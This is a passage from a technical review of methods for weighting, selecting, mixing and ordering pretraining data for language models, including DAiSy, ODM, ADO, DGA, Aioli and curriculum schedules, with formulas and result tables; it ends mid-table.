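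Training has five stages, each about 1,500 steps or 6 billion tokens long. During the first stage, all text has equal weight. Before each later stage, the method freezes the language model and updates the weighting model. It then freezes the weighting model and continues training the language model. This way, the language model never trains directly on the target set.

Yu and colleagues compared this with two static versions. One used the weighting model from the end of the first stage throughout training, and the other used the one from the last stage. The language model had 370 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on all nine benchmarks and on the eight excluding BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Two-shot prompts contain two worked examples.

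| Weighting model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot without BoolQ | Two-shot | Two-shot without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 43.0 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| Fixed, from the first stage | 44.2 | 42.8 | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| Fixed, from the last stage | 44.5 | 42.4 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| Updated at each stage | 45.0 | 43.2 | 46.4 | 45.1 |

BoolQ accounts for most of the zero-shot gain. Accuracy on it rose from 52.7% to 59.9%, but always answering "yes" would score about 62%. Without BoolQ, the updated version gains only 0.2 points over unweighted training in the zero-shot tests and 0.8 in the two-shot tests. It still beats both fixed versions in every column, though some of the margins are small.

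The version that kept the last stage's weighting model fixed throughout training was ahead after the second stage and then fell behind. Yu and colleagues suggest that it concentrated too early on expert and reasoning-heavy text, which left the language model with too little variety. The updated version used the same weighting model in its last stage, so their difference must come from the weights in earlier stages.

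They also used QuRating to score 4,096 sequences and see which text got more weight. Early on, the weighting model favoured text that scored well on writing style and facts and, less strongly, on required expertise and educational value. Later, it put more emphasis on expertise and less on writing style. It also gave more weight to ArXiv papers and to Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on programming and other subjects. This shift is surprising because the target, LAMBADA, consists of passages from novels. It agrees with the examples from MATES, in which a story ranked first early on and a page about forklift training ranked near the top later. In both methods, however, the predictor also gets more training as the run continues, so some of the shift may reflect a better predictor rather than a change in what helps the language model.

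More frequent updates made little difference. Two stages gave a zero-shot average of 44.3%, five gave 45.0% and eight gave 45.2%.

Yu and colleagues also took the weighting model trained with the 370-million-parameter model and used it, without further training, to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. With randomly chosen training text, average zero-shot accuracy rose from 46.2% to 47.7%, a larger gain than for the 370-million-parameter model. The weights no longer adapted to the model being trained, so adaptation can't explain this gain. Applying the weights added about 9% to the computation. The weighting model also raised accuracy from 48.3% to 49.7% with text selected by QuRating, but made no difference with text selected by DSIR.

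### DAiSy

DAiSy takes its measurements from text on which the model is training anyway. It uses a variant of the ghost inner product, again with a for the inputs to a linear layer and b for the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs. If V is the layer's part of the target gradient, after AdamW's rescaling, the layer contributes

**average over the document's tokens of b · (V a)**

to the document's one-step value. DAiSy adds up the contributions from all linear layers. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the document, not its square, because the target gradient is a fixed matrix and DAiSy doesn't compare pairs of tokens. It recomputes the target gradient every 200 steps and measures values on every fourth step.

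DAiSy learns from ranks instead of raw values. It converts the ranks into labels spaced along a bell curve. In a batch of five documents, for example, the labels from worst to best would be −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28.

The selector is a linear function of a document's embedding h, a list of 768 numbers from a pretrained multilingual model, plus a constant. The embeddings never change, so the developer can compute them once before training. Ridge regression finds the weights w that best fit the labels r, with a penalty on large weights. At every labelled step, DAiSy updates two running sums:

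**A ← γA + sum of h hᵀ over the documents in the batch**

**c ← γc + sum of r h over the documents in the batch**

Every ten steps, it solves for new weights:

**w = (A + pI)⁻¹ c**

Here p sets the strength of the penalty, and the decay factor γ sets how quickly old labels lose influence. The score of a new document is w · h, which takes only 769 multiplications to compute. At each step, DAiSy ranks the candidates in its buffer by this score.

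### The memory factor

With γ = 0.999, a label has a weight of 0.999 after one further labelled step, 0.998 after two and 0.37 after a thousand. The weights of all past steps add up to

**1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 1,000**

so the regression effectively uses the last 1,000 labelled steps. DAiSy labels every fourth step, which makes this about 4,000 training steps. The run with 124 million parameters has 256,000 steps, so the selector's memory covers about 1.6% of it, or 0.5 billion tokens. The 720-million-parameter model trains for only 64,000 larger steps, and the same memory covers about 6% of that run.

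A shorter memory adapts faster but leaves less data for the regression. In one of the 124-million-parameter runs, Fan and Jaggi collected 13.1 million labels, or about 200 per labelled step, which gives these approximate figures:

| γ | Memory in training steps | Labels in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 230 |

With γ = 0.1, the selector has fewer labels than the 769 weights it needs to estimate, so only the penalty on large weights keeps the solution from being arbitrary.

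Fan and Jaggi tested these settings on a small pool of 10 billion tokens, with 16 times as many candidates as the batch needed. At that rate, DAiSy goes through the pool about every 4,800 steps, so a document selected every time would appear in training more than 50 times. With γ at 0.999 or 0.99, the model overfitted to a narrow set of documents. The best setting was 0.9, even though it leaves only two or three labels per weight. With γ = 0.1, the model trained on 84% of the pool, compared with 43% for γ = 0.9, but it ended with a higher loss on the target tasks than with γ = 0.9.

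The best memory may be much longer when text doesn't repeat, because a document's value falls fastest when the model has just trained on it. The selector also can't distinguish documents the model has trained on from similar ones it hasn't, so it can only lower the scores of everything with a similar embedding.

### Label noise, staleness and cost

| | MATES | Data Weighting Model | DAiSy |
|---|---|---|---|
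| Source of labels | One real training step per document | Gradient through one weighted step | Backward pass of ordinary training |
| Documents labelled | Random held-out text | Random training text | Text the selector has chosen |
| Time between updates | 5.2 billion tokens | 6 billion tokens | 1.3 million tokens |
| Work to score text | Full pass through BERT | Full pass through a 370-million-parameter model | 769 multiplications, given the embedding |

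MATES has the most direct labels because they come from real training steps, which include the optimizer's rescaling and the curvature of the loss. But it has only 160,000 labels, and all the probes in a round use the same checkpoint, so the predictor can't average out errors from that checkpoint's accidental features when they affect similar documents in the same way. DAiSy's labels are less exact because they assume a small step and use a target gradient up to 200 steps old, but it collects about 80 times as many over a whole run. With γ = 0.999, its selector draws on about 200,000 labels at a time, from a thousand different states of the model. The Data Weighting Model's formula assumes plain gradient descent, although the language model trains with Adam. None of the three methods can average out errors that come from a small or unrepresentative target set.

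Another weakness of DAiSy's labels is that they cover only documents that already scored well, so a type of text that the selector rejects early on may become useful later without ever getting a label. Ranking the labels within each batch also hides any fall in the batch's overall value, because the best document gets the same label whether the batch is excellent or nearly useless. Including some random text in each batch would help with both problems. Fan and Jaggi mention a run with 25% exploration, which presumably did this.

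On average, a MATES score is about 2.6 billion tokens old when the model uses it, and the labels behind a DAiSy score are about 0.5 billion tokens old. It is unclear how much this difference matters for text that doesn't repeat. More frequent updates didn't help MATES late in training, although a predictor that was never updated did worse. For code, Xing and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, so the rankings probably change only moderately over a few billion tokens.

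DAiSy adds the least computation during training. Fan and Jaggi report an overhead of 5.6% of training computation, nearly all of it for the labels. When they ran MATES with a 124-million-parameter model, probing, fitting and scoring took 37 of 66.5 GPU-hours. The Data Weighting Model has to process every training sequence. This takes about a third as much computation as training a language model of the same size, not counting the Data Weighting Model's own training.

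But the 5.6% doesn't include computing the embeddings. The embedding model is about the size of BERT, and processing a token with it takes roughly a fifth as much computation as training the 124-million-parameter model on one. With four candidate tokens for every training token, embedding the full text of all candidates would add about 80% to the computation needed to train that model, or about 16% for the 720-million-parameter model. Developers can reuse the embeddings in later runs, but not MATES's scores, which depend on the state of one particular model.

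## Does it help to adjust the mix of sources during training?

Developers can re-score whole sources instead of single documents and change how much of the training text comes from each. With seven sources, they have only six shares to set, since the shares must add up to 100%. Scores for whole sources are also less noisy. If the errors for single documents are independent, the average over 10,000 documents has a typical error 100 times smaller than that of a single document. Averaging doesn't remove errors caused by the checkpoint or the target set.

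Changing a source's share can't favor some of its documents over others. Raising the share of web pages adds textbooks and shop pages in the same proportion as before. A source's average can also hide opposite changes within it, as it did for brackets in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. Results therefore depend on how developers divide the text. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which dividing text by topic worked better than dividing it by source, with the same mixing method and training budget.

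### Rules for updating the shares

The two usual baselines, DoReMi and RegMix, fix each source's share of the data before the main run. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) trains a small reference model and then a small proxy model, giving more weight to the sources where the proxy's loss exceeds the reference's by the most. The weights change while the proxy trains, and the main run uses their average. RegMix trains hundreds of tiny models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

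Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, treat the choice of source as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing. Their method, Online Data Mixing (ODM), uses the training loss on a source as its payout. Write p_i for the share of source i, L_i for its loss, K for the number of sources and t for the step. After training on source i, ODM updates a running average R_i and then the shares:

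**R_i ← α R_i + (1 − α) L_i / p_i**

**new p_i = (1 − Kε) × e^(εR_i) / (sum of e^(εR) over all sources) + ε**

**where ε = √(ln K / (K t))**

The exploration rate ε guarantees every source a minimum share, which shrinks during training.

As with single documents, a high loss may only mean that the text is hard to predict. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, therefore fit a curve to each source's loss during the run. With n for the amount of training so far, the curve is

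**L_i(n) = floor_i + β_i n^(−α_i)**

Its slope predicts how much the loss will fall with a little more training. The method, ADO, turns this into a preference:

**preference for source i ∝ μ_i × λ_i × α_i × (L_i − floor_i)**

μ_i is the source's share of the available tokens, and λ_i is proportional to the square root of its recent share in training. If the loss on a source is falling even though the model has hardly trained on it, training on other sources is probably causing the drop, so λ_i lowers the preference for that source. The source's new share is 10% of its current preference plus 90% of the average of all its past preferences, with a minimum of 1%.

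ODM and ADO have no target set. Dynamic Gradient Alignment (DGA), from Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024), in *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing*, adapts the mixture to a small set of target examples. It periodically compares the gradient of each source's loss with the gradient of the target loss L:

**a_i = ⟨∇ℓ_i(θ), ∇L(θ)⟩**

**new p_i ∝ old p_i × e^(η a_i)**

Apart from a factor of the learning rate, a_i is the source's one-step value under plain gradient descent. Each update needs one gradient per source and one for the target, so with seven sources and an update every 100 steps, DGA adds 8% to the computation.

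Take an invented model that trains on three equally large sources in equal shares, with programming questions as the target:

| | Web pages | Code | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Estimated floor | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Speed of learning, α | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient match with the target, a | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| New share under ODM | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| New share under ADO | 34% | 34% | 32% |
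| New share under DGA | 30% | 45% | 25% |

For ODM, dividing the losses by one third gives payouts of 9, 3.6 and 9.9. At about step 146, ε is 0.05, so the exponentials are 1.57, 1.20 and 1.64, which make up 36%, 27% and 37% of their sum. Multiplying each of these shares by 0.85 and adding 0.05 gives the shares in the table. For ADO, speed times distance from the floor is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the preferences are 40%, 40% and 20%. Blending them with past preferences of one third each gives 34%, 34% and 32%. For DGA with η = 1, the exponentials are 1.11, 1.65 and 0.90.

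ODM gives novels the largest share even though the model has almost nothing left to learn from them. Its rule also makes the shares more equal as training continues, because ε shrinks while R_i, a running average, doesn't grow to compensate. With the same losses at step 10,000, all three shares would be between 32.6% and 33.8%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, use a different measure, group influence. With a sign that makes positive values helpful, it is

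**value of group S = ∇L(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ × (sum of ∇ℓ(x; θ) over the documents in S)**

H is the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse replaces the optimizer's rescaling in the one-step value. TiKMiX adds up the gradients of a group before multiplying by H⁻¹, so it does this compute-heavy multiplication only once per group. The derivation assumes that the parameters already minimize the training loss, which isn't true partway through a run.

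TiKMiX measures the influence of every source on several benchmarks. For any mixture, it can then estimate the benefit P to each benchmark, relative to the most that any single source could provide. It looks for the shares that minimize

**(standard deviation of the P's) − (sum of the P's) − (entropy of the shares)**

The entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, so the method favours mixtures that help a lot, help all the benchmarks about equally and stay diverse. The new mixture must also help every benchmark at least as much as the previous one did. This version is called TiKMiX-D. Another version, TiKMiX-M, also measures the influence of many similar mixtures and uses a regression to look for a better one.

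### Do the best shares change?

Wang and colleagues divided RefinedWeb into 26 topics. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion parameters on 700 billion, and tracked each topic's influence on benchmarks such as ARC and MMLU. The topics' influence changed during training and differed between the two models, even when they trained on the same data. The paper shows these changes in charts but gives no rank correlations between checkpoints or repeated measurements, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is noise. The scores are still informative, since total influence across ten mixtures had a correlation of 0.79 with the average benchmark score of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens.

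ADO's shares also depended on model size. The share of GitHub code was high at first and then declined for the model with 124 million parameters, while for the model with 1.3 billion it fell quickly and rose again towards the end.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Aioli*. They trained models with 160 million parameters on a mixture of two sources, then continued from steps 2,000 and 4,000 with different mixtures for 100 steps to estimate how much training on each source lowers the total loss on both. In one case, the estimates at step 2,000 were 0.135 for GitHub code and 0.098 for C4 web text. At step 4,000 they were 0.016 and 0.017, so the order changed, but the second result is practically a tie. For arXiv papers and Stack Exchange, the order never changed, whatever the initial mixture.

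### Equal shares are hard to beat

Chen and colleagues also compared mixing methods with stratified sampling, which simply gives every source an equal share. They used six combinations of two, three or seven sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned web and reference corpus, and measured test perplexity averaged equally over the sources. Negative numbers are improvements over equal shares:

| Method | Combinations improved | Best change | Worst change |
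|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

Of the five earlier methods, only Skill-It changes the mixture during the main run. Grid search tries up to ten fixed mixtures, Data Mixing Laws fits a formula to the results of such runs, and DoGE, a forerunner of DGA, averages the source weights from a proxy model. The failures are therefore mostly failures to find good fixed shares. The test also favors equal shares, because every source counts equally in the average and the runs are short, at 82 or 655 million tokens. In the ADO experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 125 billion tokens averaged 55.7% accuracy with equal shares and 58.5% with natural shares, which are proportional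 to each source's token count. In a run of that length, equal shares repeat small sources many times.

To explain the failures, Chen and colleagues wrote the methods that adjust weights step by step as versions of one formula:

**next loss on source i = current loss on source i − sum over j of A_ij p_j**

A_ij is the effect of training on source j on the loss for source i. When they fitted A to real training runs, the formula explained about 95% of the variation in loss. The form was therefore fine, but the methods used poor values for A. DoReMi, for example, assumes that a source helps only itself. For arXiv and Stack Exchange, the fitted effects were:

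| | Training on arXiv | Training on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss on arXiv | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| Fall in loss on Stack Exchange | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Total | 0.274 | 0.282 |

Stack Exchange is slightly more useful overall because training on it helps more with arXiv than training on arXiv helps with Stack Exchange. Fitting the same data without effects between sources gave totals of 0.284 and 0.238, which would favour arXiv. Across methods and datasets, more accurate values of A were associated with better results, but this accounted for only about half of the variation.

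Their own method, Aioli, measures A during the run. It divides training into 20 rounds and starts each round with short stretches of training on mixtures tilted towards one source after another. It records how much each stretch lowers each loss, solves for A, and updates the shares:

**new p_j ∝ old p_j × e^(η × sum over i of A_ij)**

Aioli rescales A in every round because the updates would otherwise shrink as the losses level off. The measurements take up to 29% of a round, but the model also learns from the text used for them, and Aioli requires no extra training runs.

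Aioli lowered perplexity by 0.27 on average, or about 0.8%. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity by 0.28 and 0.40 on the two combinations tested. On downstream tasks, Aioli scored 31.1% and equal shares scored 30.5%. Data Mixing Laws scored 33.3%, even though it had the worst perplexity on the same seven sources. Almost all of its lead came from BoolQ, so these tasks are not very informative about models this small.

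### A better constant mixture

Suppose a run starts with 90% web pages and 10% code, but an even split would be best throughout. An adaptive method that moves to equal shares early and stays there will beat a run that keeps the starting mixture, even if the value of each source never changes. Researchers can check for this by training a second model with the adaptive run's average shares held constant. If the adaptive run still does better by more than chance would explain, the timing of its changes must have helped.

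ODM is especially open to this objection. Albalak and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens from the 22 sources of the Pile. ODM reached the final perplexity of DoReMi's fixed weights in 19% fewer steps, and that of the Pile's original weights in 30% fewer. But ODM's shares moved closer to equal, as its formula implies, and the perplexity measure counts all 22 sources equally. Fixed equal shares might therefore have achieved much of the same gain, but the study did not include them as a baseline. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison with a 124-million-parameter model and found average downstream accuracies of 46.1% for ODM, 45.7% for equal shares and 46.3% for natural shares.

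Albalak and colleagues report that most sources' shares of the training mix settled by about step 40,000 of 100,000. But their chart shows cumulative shares, which tend to settle even if the mix that would help the model most keeps changing.

ADO had higher average accuracy than natural shares, with 47.0% compared with 46.3% at 124 million parameters and 59.0% compared with 58.5% at 1.3 billion. The larger model's gain over DoReMi's weights was 1.5 points, so about two thirds of that advantage disappears when ADO is compared with natural shares, a better fixed baseline. ADO's loss was slightly higher than that of natural shares on the Pile itself but lower on SlimPajama and FineWeb. Jiang and colleagues note that averaged weights worked better than changing ones in the work on both DoReMi and DoGE, which is why ADO gives so much weight to past preferences.

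TiKMiX reported larger gains. At 1 billion parameters, models trained with TiKMiX-D and TiKMiX-M averaged 45.5% and 45.9% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for RegMix. This could be partly because TiKMiX chooses each source's share of the data for its influence on benchmarks, while RegMix chooses shares to minimize a validation loss. TiKMiX-D's gain over RegMix was 2.2 points on the five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues call in-domain and 1.0 on the other four. On the eight tasks with published scores for both model sizes, its gain fell from 1.5 points at 1 billion parameters to less than half a point at 7 billion.

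It is also unclear how much the mixture changed during these runs. Wang and colleagues describe two stages of 500 billion tokens with one adjustment between them, but also say that the mixture changed every 200 billion tokens. If it changed only once, TiKMiX would be close to choosing a fixed mixture halfway through training. They did not test keeping their average mixture constant throughout, so their results can't show whether any benefit came from changing the mixture over time or from using better proportions overall.

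Some of Aioli's largest gains clearly come from correcting poor mixtures. In one experiment, the other methods had to learn their mixtures from much shorter runs, and Aioli then adjusted those mixtures during the full run. This improved 28 of 30 results. The largest improvement cut perplexity from 37.7 to 25.7, but equal shares alone gave 26.4. Aioli returns to roughly equal shares before it starts adjusting, which probably accounts for most of the improvement.

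DGA outperformed a fixed mixture in two situations, for different reasons. The fixed mixture gave each source a share equal to the fraction of target examples that most resembled it. When the sources were small, the model overfitted to those with large shares, and DGA could reduce their weight. In this case the value of the sources did change, because the model saw the same text repeatedly. When there were fewer target examples than sources, the fixed mixture was a poor choice of weights because it gave many useful sources a share of zero. Fan and colleagues also prove that if the target is a mixture of the sources, training on that fixed mixture until the loss reaches its minimum gives the lowest possible target loss. Changing the shares can then help only because real runs have limited text and time.

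### Evidence that timing matters

On the seven-source dataset, Aioli's average shares were almost equal, ranging from 14.0% to 14.4% in the one run reported. Perplexity was still 0.24 lower than with constant equal shares, and a better average mix can hardly explain that gain. But a version that measured A once and then kept its shares fixed did even better on this dataset, lowering perplexity by 0.33. Over all six combinations, the fixed version lowered perplexity by 0.14 on average, about half as much as the full method.

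The best evidence comes from a search that didn't use an adaptive rule. Chen and colleagues split short training runs into two halves and, for each of three pairs of sources, tried all 81 combinations of nine mixtures, including the nine that kept the mixture constant. For arXiv and Stack Exchange, a constant mixture with 40% arXiv was best. For the other two pairs, changing the mixture halfway worked better than any constant mixture. The best schedule for GitHub and C4 raised GitHub's share from 30% to 60%, and the best one for books and Stack Exchange raised the share of books by the same amount. The search used only one random seed. The learning rate was also falling during the runs, so the best order of mixtures may partly reflect the learning-rate schedule.

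An adaptive method could easily have missed the best order for GitHub and C4. Choosing the best mixture for the first half of training and then the best one for the second gave 60% GitHub followed by 40%, whereas the best schedule increased GitHub's share. Using more GitHub data early did help at step 2,000, but the final perplexity was 36.5, compared with 34.7 for the best schedule.

Jiang and colleagues found that the order of training examples can matter even when the data are identical. They searched for a good order in which to train a logistic regression and a small neural network, using each example once. The order they found clearly beat random order, and the gain couldn't come from a better mixture because both orders used the same examples. However, the search took far more computation than ordinary training. The order also clearly beat random order when the models started from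 new random parameters, so its benefit didn't depend on reacting to a particular model.

### Newer results

Later results are mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) compared ODM with DoReMi and with fixed natural shares on SlimPajama. After 6 billion tokens, ODM had the highest MMLU accuracy, but its score of 26.0% was barely better than guessing, and its overall perplexity was worse than with natural shares. After 30 billion tokens, ODM had the lowest perplexity on most sources, but DoReMi's fixed weights gave the highest MMLU accuracy.

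The survey by Chen and colleagues also describes newer adaptive methods. Velocitune and GRAPE give more weight to the sources on which the model is making the slowest progress, whereas ADO gives more weight to those on which the loss is predicted to fall fastest. Such different rules can all produce gains, possibly because much of the benefit comes from abandoning poor starting shares. The survey concludes that learned mixtures often transfer badly to other models and datasets, and that equal and proportional shares are still strong baselines.

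In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) extend RegMix by using losses from throughout the small models' training, not only the final ones. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens of the Pile and changed the mixture five times. Average accuracy on 13 tasks was between 47.9% and 48.4%, compared with 47.4% for RegMix's fixed mixture. Adjusting the mixture in response to the large model's own loss added only 0.2 to 0.35 points over changes planned before the run. Further tests varied the number of changes, the size of the small models and a correction for model size. Every variant beat the fixed mixture, but no test held the sources' average shares over training constant. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with Aioli or TiKMiX, because those experiments used different corpora, sources, model sizes and benchmarks.

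## Can a schedule fixed in advance do the same job?

If the value of text changes predictably, developers can plan for the change instead of scoring text during training. Zhao and colleagues got most of their gain from mixture changes planned before the run. Developers can also plan the order of individual documents, called a curriculum. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) calls a curriculum static if it is planned in advance and adaptive if it responds to the model. Most curricula run from easy to hard, but the term covers any planned order.

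### Easy text first

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested static curricula by training more than 200 models. Most had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text at a constant learning rate. The researchers used six measures of a text's difficulty: compressibility, tokens per word, readability, vocabulary variety, length, and perplexity under a simple language model. They chose these six from fifteen candidates because the measures correlate little with one another, so a document can be easy by one and hard by another.

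When Zhang and colleagues sorted the text strictly from easy to hard, five of the six difficulty measures beat random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but most of the lead was gone by the end. Sorting by vocabulary did best, with a peak accuracy 1.8% above that of random order. Sorting by perplexity worked well at first, but performance then dropped, probably because much of the highest-perplexity text is noise. They also tried running through all the difficulty levels ten times, which helped when the text was sorted by compression or length, but not when it was sorted by the other four measures.

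Part of the benefit came from filtering. For three of the curricula, the researchers took the text that the model had used before its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new model beat the random baseline, which had also trained on the hardest text, but did worse than the model that had trained on the same text in curriculum order.

A curriculum worked best as a warm-up. A model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then 10 billion in random order, had 2.6% higher accuracy than one trained in random order throughout. The gain was 2.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens. Both models in each comparison finished on randomly ordered text, so the gain can't come from ending on text that resembles the benchmarks.

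These results call for caution because the learning rate never fell, and Luo and colleagues found that learning rate decay removes most of the advantage of sorting data by quality. The benchmarks are also hard for models this small. A 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged about 46.5% on the eight tests, and on four of them it did no better than guessing or always giving the most common answer. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated six of their best settings twice more, the gains remained on average.

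### The same phases in a different order

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, studied much longer training runs. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, with the text either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. At 1 billion parameters, they compared only random order and sorting by verb variety.

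To see whether the order of the training text changes how a model develops, researchers recorded 14 summary measures of the parameters at each checkpoint. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a series of measurements into a few recurring states. When they used five states, 14-million-parameter language models went through the same phases whatever the order of the text, and differed only in how long they spent in each. A schedule fixed in advance needs the phases to be predictable in this way, but if the order of the text also changes how long they last, developers can't simply take the timing from an ordinary training run.

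The curricula mainly helped the smallest models late in training. At 10 to 60 billion tokens, all the data orders gave similar results. Later, the loss of the small models trained in random order began to rise, and the matrix that produces their predictions became dominated by a few directions. The sorted runs largely avoided both problems. However, 300 billion tokens is more than 21,000 per parameter for the smallest model, and the differences between orders nearly disappeared in models with 410 million parameters.

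Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb-variety order in a small model, and much of its accuracy advantage disappeared. The direction of the order therefore seems to matter, but difficulty may not be the reason. Sorting by word frequency, for example, puts much of the GitHub code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. A curriculum based on a property of the words can therefore unintentionally change when the model sees each source.

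### Orders built from measured influence

A curriculum can also use scores from a model's own training. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, first trained a model in random order and saved a checkpoint after each of ten epochs. At each checkpoint they scored every document z by

**influence of z = cosine of the angle between ∇ℓ(z) and the average gradient of the training set**

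This score is close to the one-step value under plain gradient descent, with the whole training set as the target, except that it doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients. Typical documents score higher than outliers. The researchers then trained new models from scratch, sorting the documents in each epoch by their scores from the same epoch of the first run.

They used about 10 million words and two kinds of model, RoBERTa with 126 million parameters and Llama with 97 million. RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words, while Llama predicts the next token. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for one of the best orders, which runs from low to high influence:

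| Training text | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, sorted | Llama, random | Llama, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 46.6 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 55.4 |
| Equal words per stage of difficulty | 51.2 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Also equal document lengths | 49.2 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 52.7 |

The gains are large, but sorting from high to low worked about as well as sorting from low to high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting may help by putting similar documents in the same batch. If so, the benefit has little to do with which data is most useful to the model at a given moment.

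The baselines were also weak. Llama's random-order runs on the first two sets ended with a higher loss on held-out text than they started with, so training had apparently gone wrong. On the third set, where this didn't happen, sorting added only 0.4 points. For RoBERTa on the standard set, a handmade order that ran from children's speech to books gained 11.8 points, more than the influence order in the table did.

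Some of the curricula split the text into ten groups by total influence and trained on one group after another, without returning to earlier ones. Only these curricula could show whether different documents belong in different parts of the run. They did worse than the orders that covered all the text in each epoch, and for Llama the worst of them scored 3 to 5 points below random order.

### High scores at the end

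Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, reused quality scores that developers normally compute only for filtering. They trained models with 160 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and varied which documents came in the first and last tenths of training. All the runs used the same documents. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in per cent:

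| Start of training | Low scores at the end | Mixed scores at the end | High scores at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 37.12 | 37.10 | 38.33 |
| Mixed scores | 36.93 | 37.09 | 37.53 |
| Low scores | 36.92 | 37.29 | 38.28 |

Ending with high-scoring text helped in every row, while starting with it made almost no difference when the rest was mixed. In the last column, high-scoring and low-scoring starts both beat a mixed start by about 0.8 points, and it is hard to see why opposite choices would help equally. The random baseline varied by only 0.08 points between repeats, but the other orders may vary more.

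Sorting all the text from low to high scores gave 37.61% accuracy, less than simply putting high scores at the end and low scores at the start. Dai and colleagues found a likely reason in the perplexity on the lowest-scoring tenth of the text, which dropped quickly during the first 30% of a sorted run, then rose again in the second half as the model forgot what it had learnt. Running through the scores from low to high three times, with a third of the documents each time, prevented this rise and gave 38.15%. With a hundred passes, accuracy fell to 36.97%, about the same as with random order.

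Dai and colleagues' final schedules move from low to high scores, but revisit a range of scores at set points and shuffle documents locally. In runs of 50 billion tokens, one of these schedules raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 47.7% to 49.9%. They extrapolate that the best schedule would lower the loss by 0.07 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens and by 0.02 for a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion.

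### Why the results are mixed

These curricula all change more than difficulty. Sorting moves whole sources earlier or later in training, makes batches more uniform and determines which text the model sees last. It can also leave the model without any review of what it learned early. Two curricula that run from easy to hard may therefore have little else in common.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a large-scale example. In a stage of 0.99 trillion tokens, its developers ordered general text by the complexity of its vocabulary. They mixed in code and mathematics separately, because vocabulary is a poor measure of how hard those are. In a test of the schedule on a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 1.99 to 0.81 bits per byte on code and from 0.97 to 0.94 on mathematics. It rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on general benchmarks, even though the curriculum ordered only general text. The gain on code probably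 came from how the schedule distributed code.

Whether a curriculum helps also depends on the amount and quality of the data. *Level Up* (2026) notes that many curricula failed to beat the baseline in the BabyLM challenge, a contest for models trained on about as many words as a child hears. It adds that detailed studies find benefits mainly when data are scarce or noisy. Large pretraining runs have plenty of text, and developers have usually filtered out the worst of it.

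### Changing the mixture in phases

Developers of large models more often use a coarser schedule with a mid-training phase. According to *ReMiT* (2026), this phase usually has more science, mathematics, code and reasoning text than the phase before it.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained first on 14.6 trillion tokens of broad text, then on 3 trillion with more code, records of software changes and text dense in knowledge or reasoning. Mid-training added 750 billion tokens, mostly on software engineering, tool use and long documents. In the first half of mid-training, 21% of the text came from the earlier training data, to make the change less abrupt. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a simpler plan, with four epochs of 570 billion tokens of good web text followed by a pool of 1.26 trillion tokens rich in instructions, code and mathematics.

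Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAVINCI-LLM*, published the reasoning behind their recipe as well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens in four phases:

| Tokens | Web text | Code | Science and mathematics | Questions and answers | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 trillion | 68% | 10% | 22% | 0% | Constant at its peak |
| Next 2 trillion | 55% | 12% | 33% | 0% | Falls to a tenth |
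| Next 1 trillion | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | Constant at a tenth |
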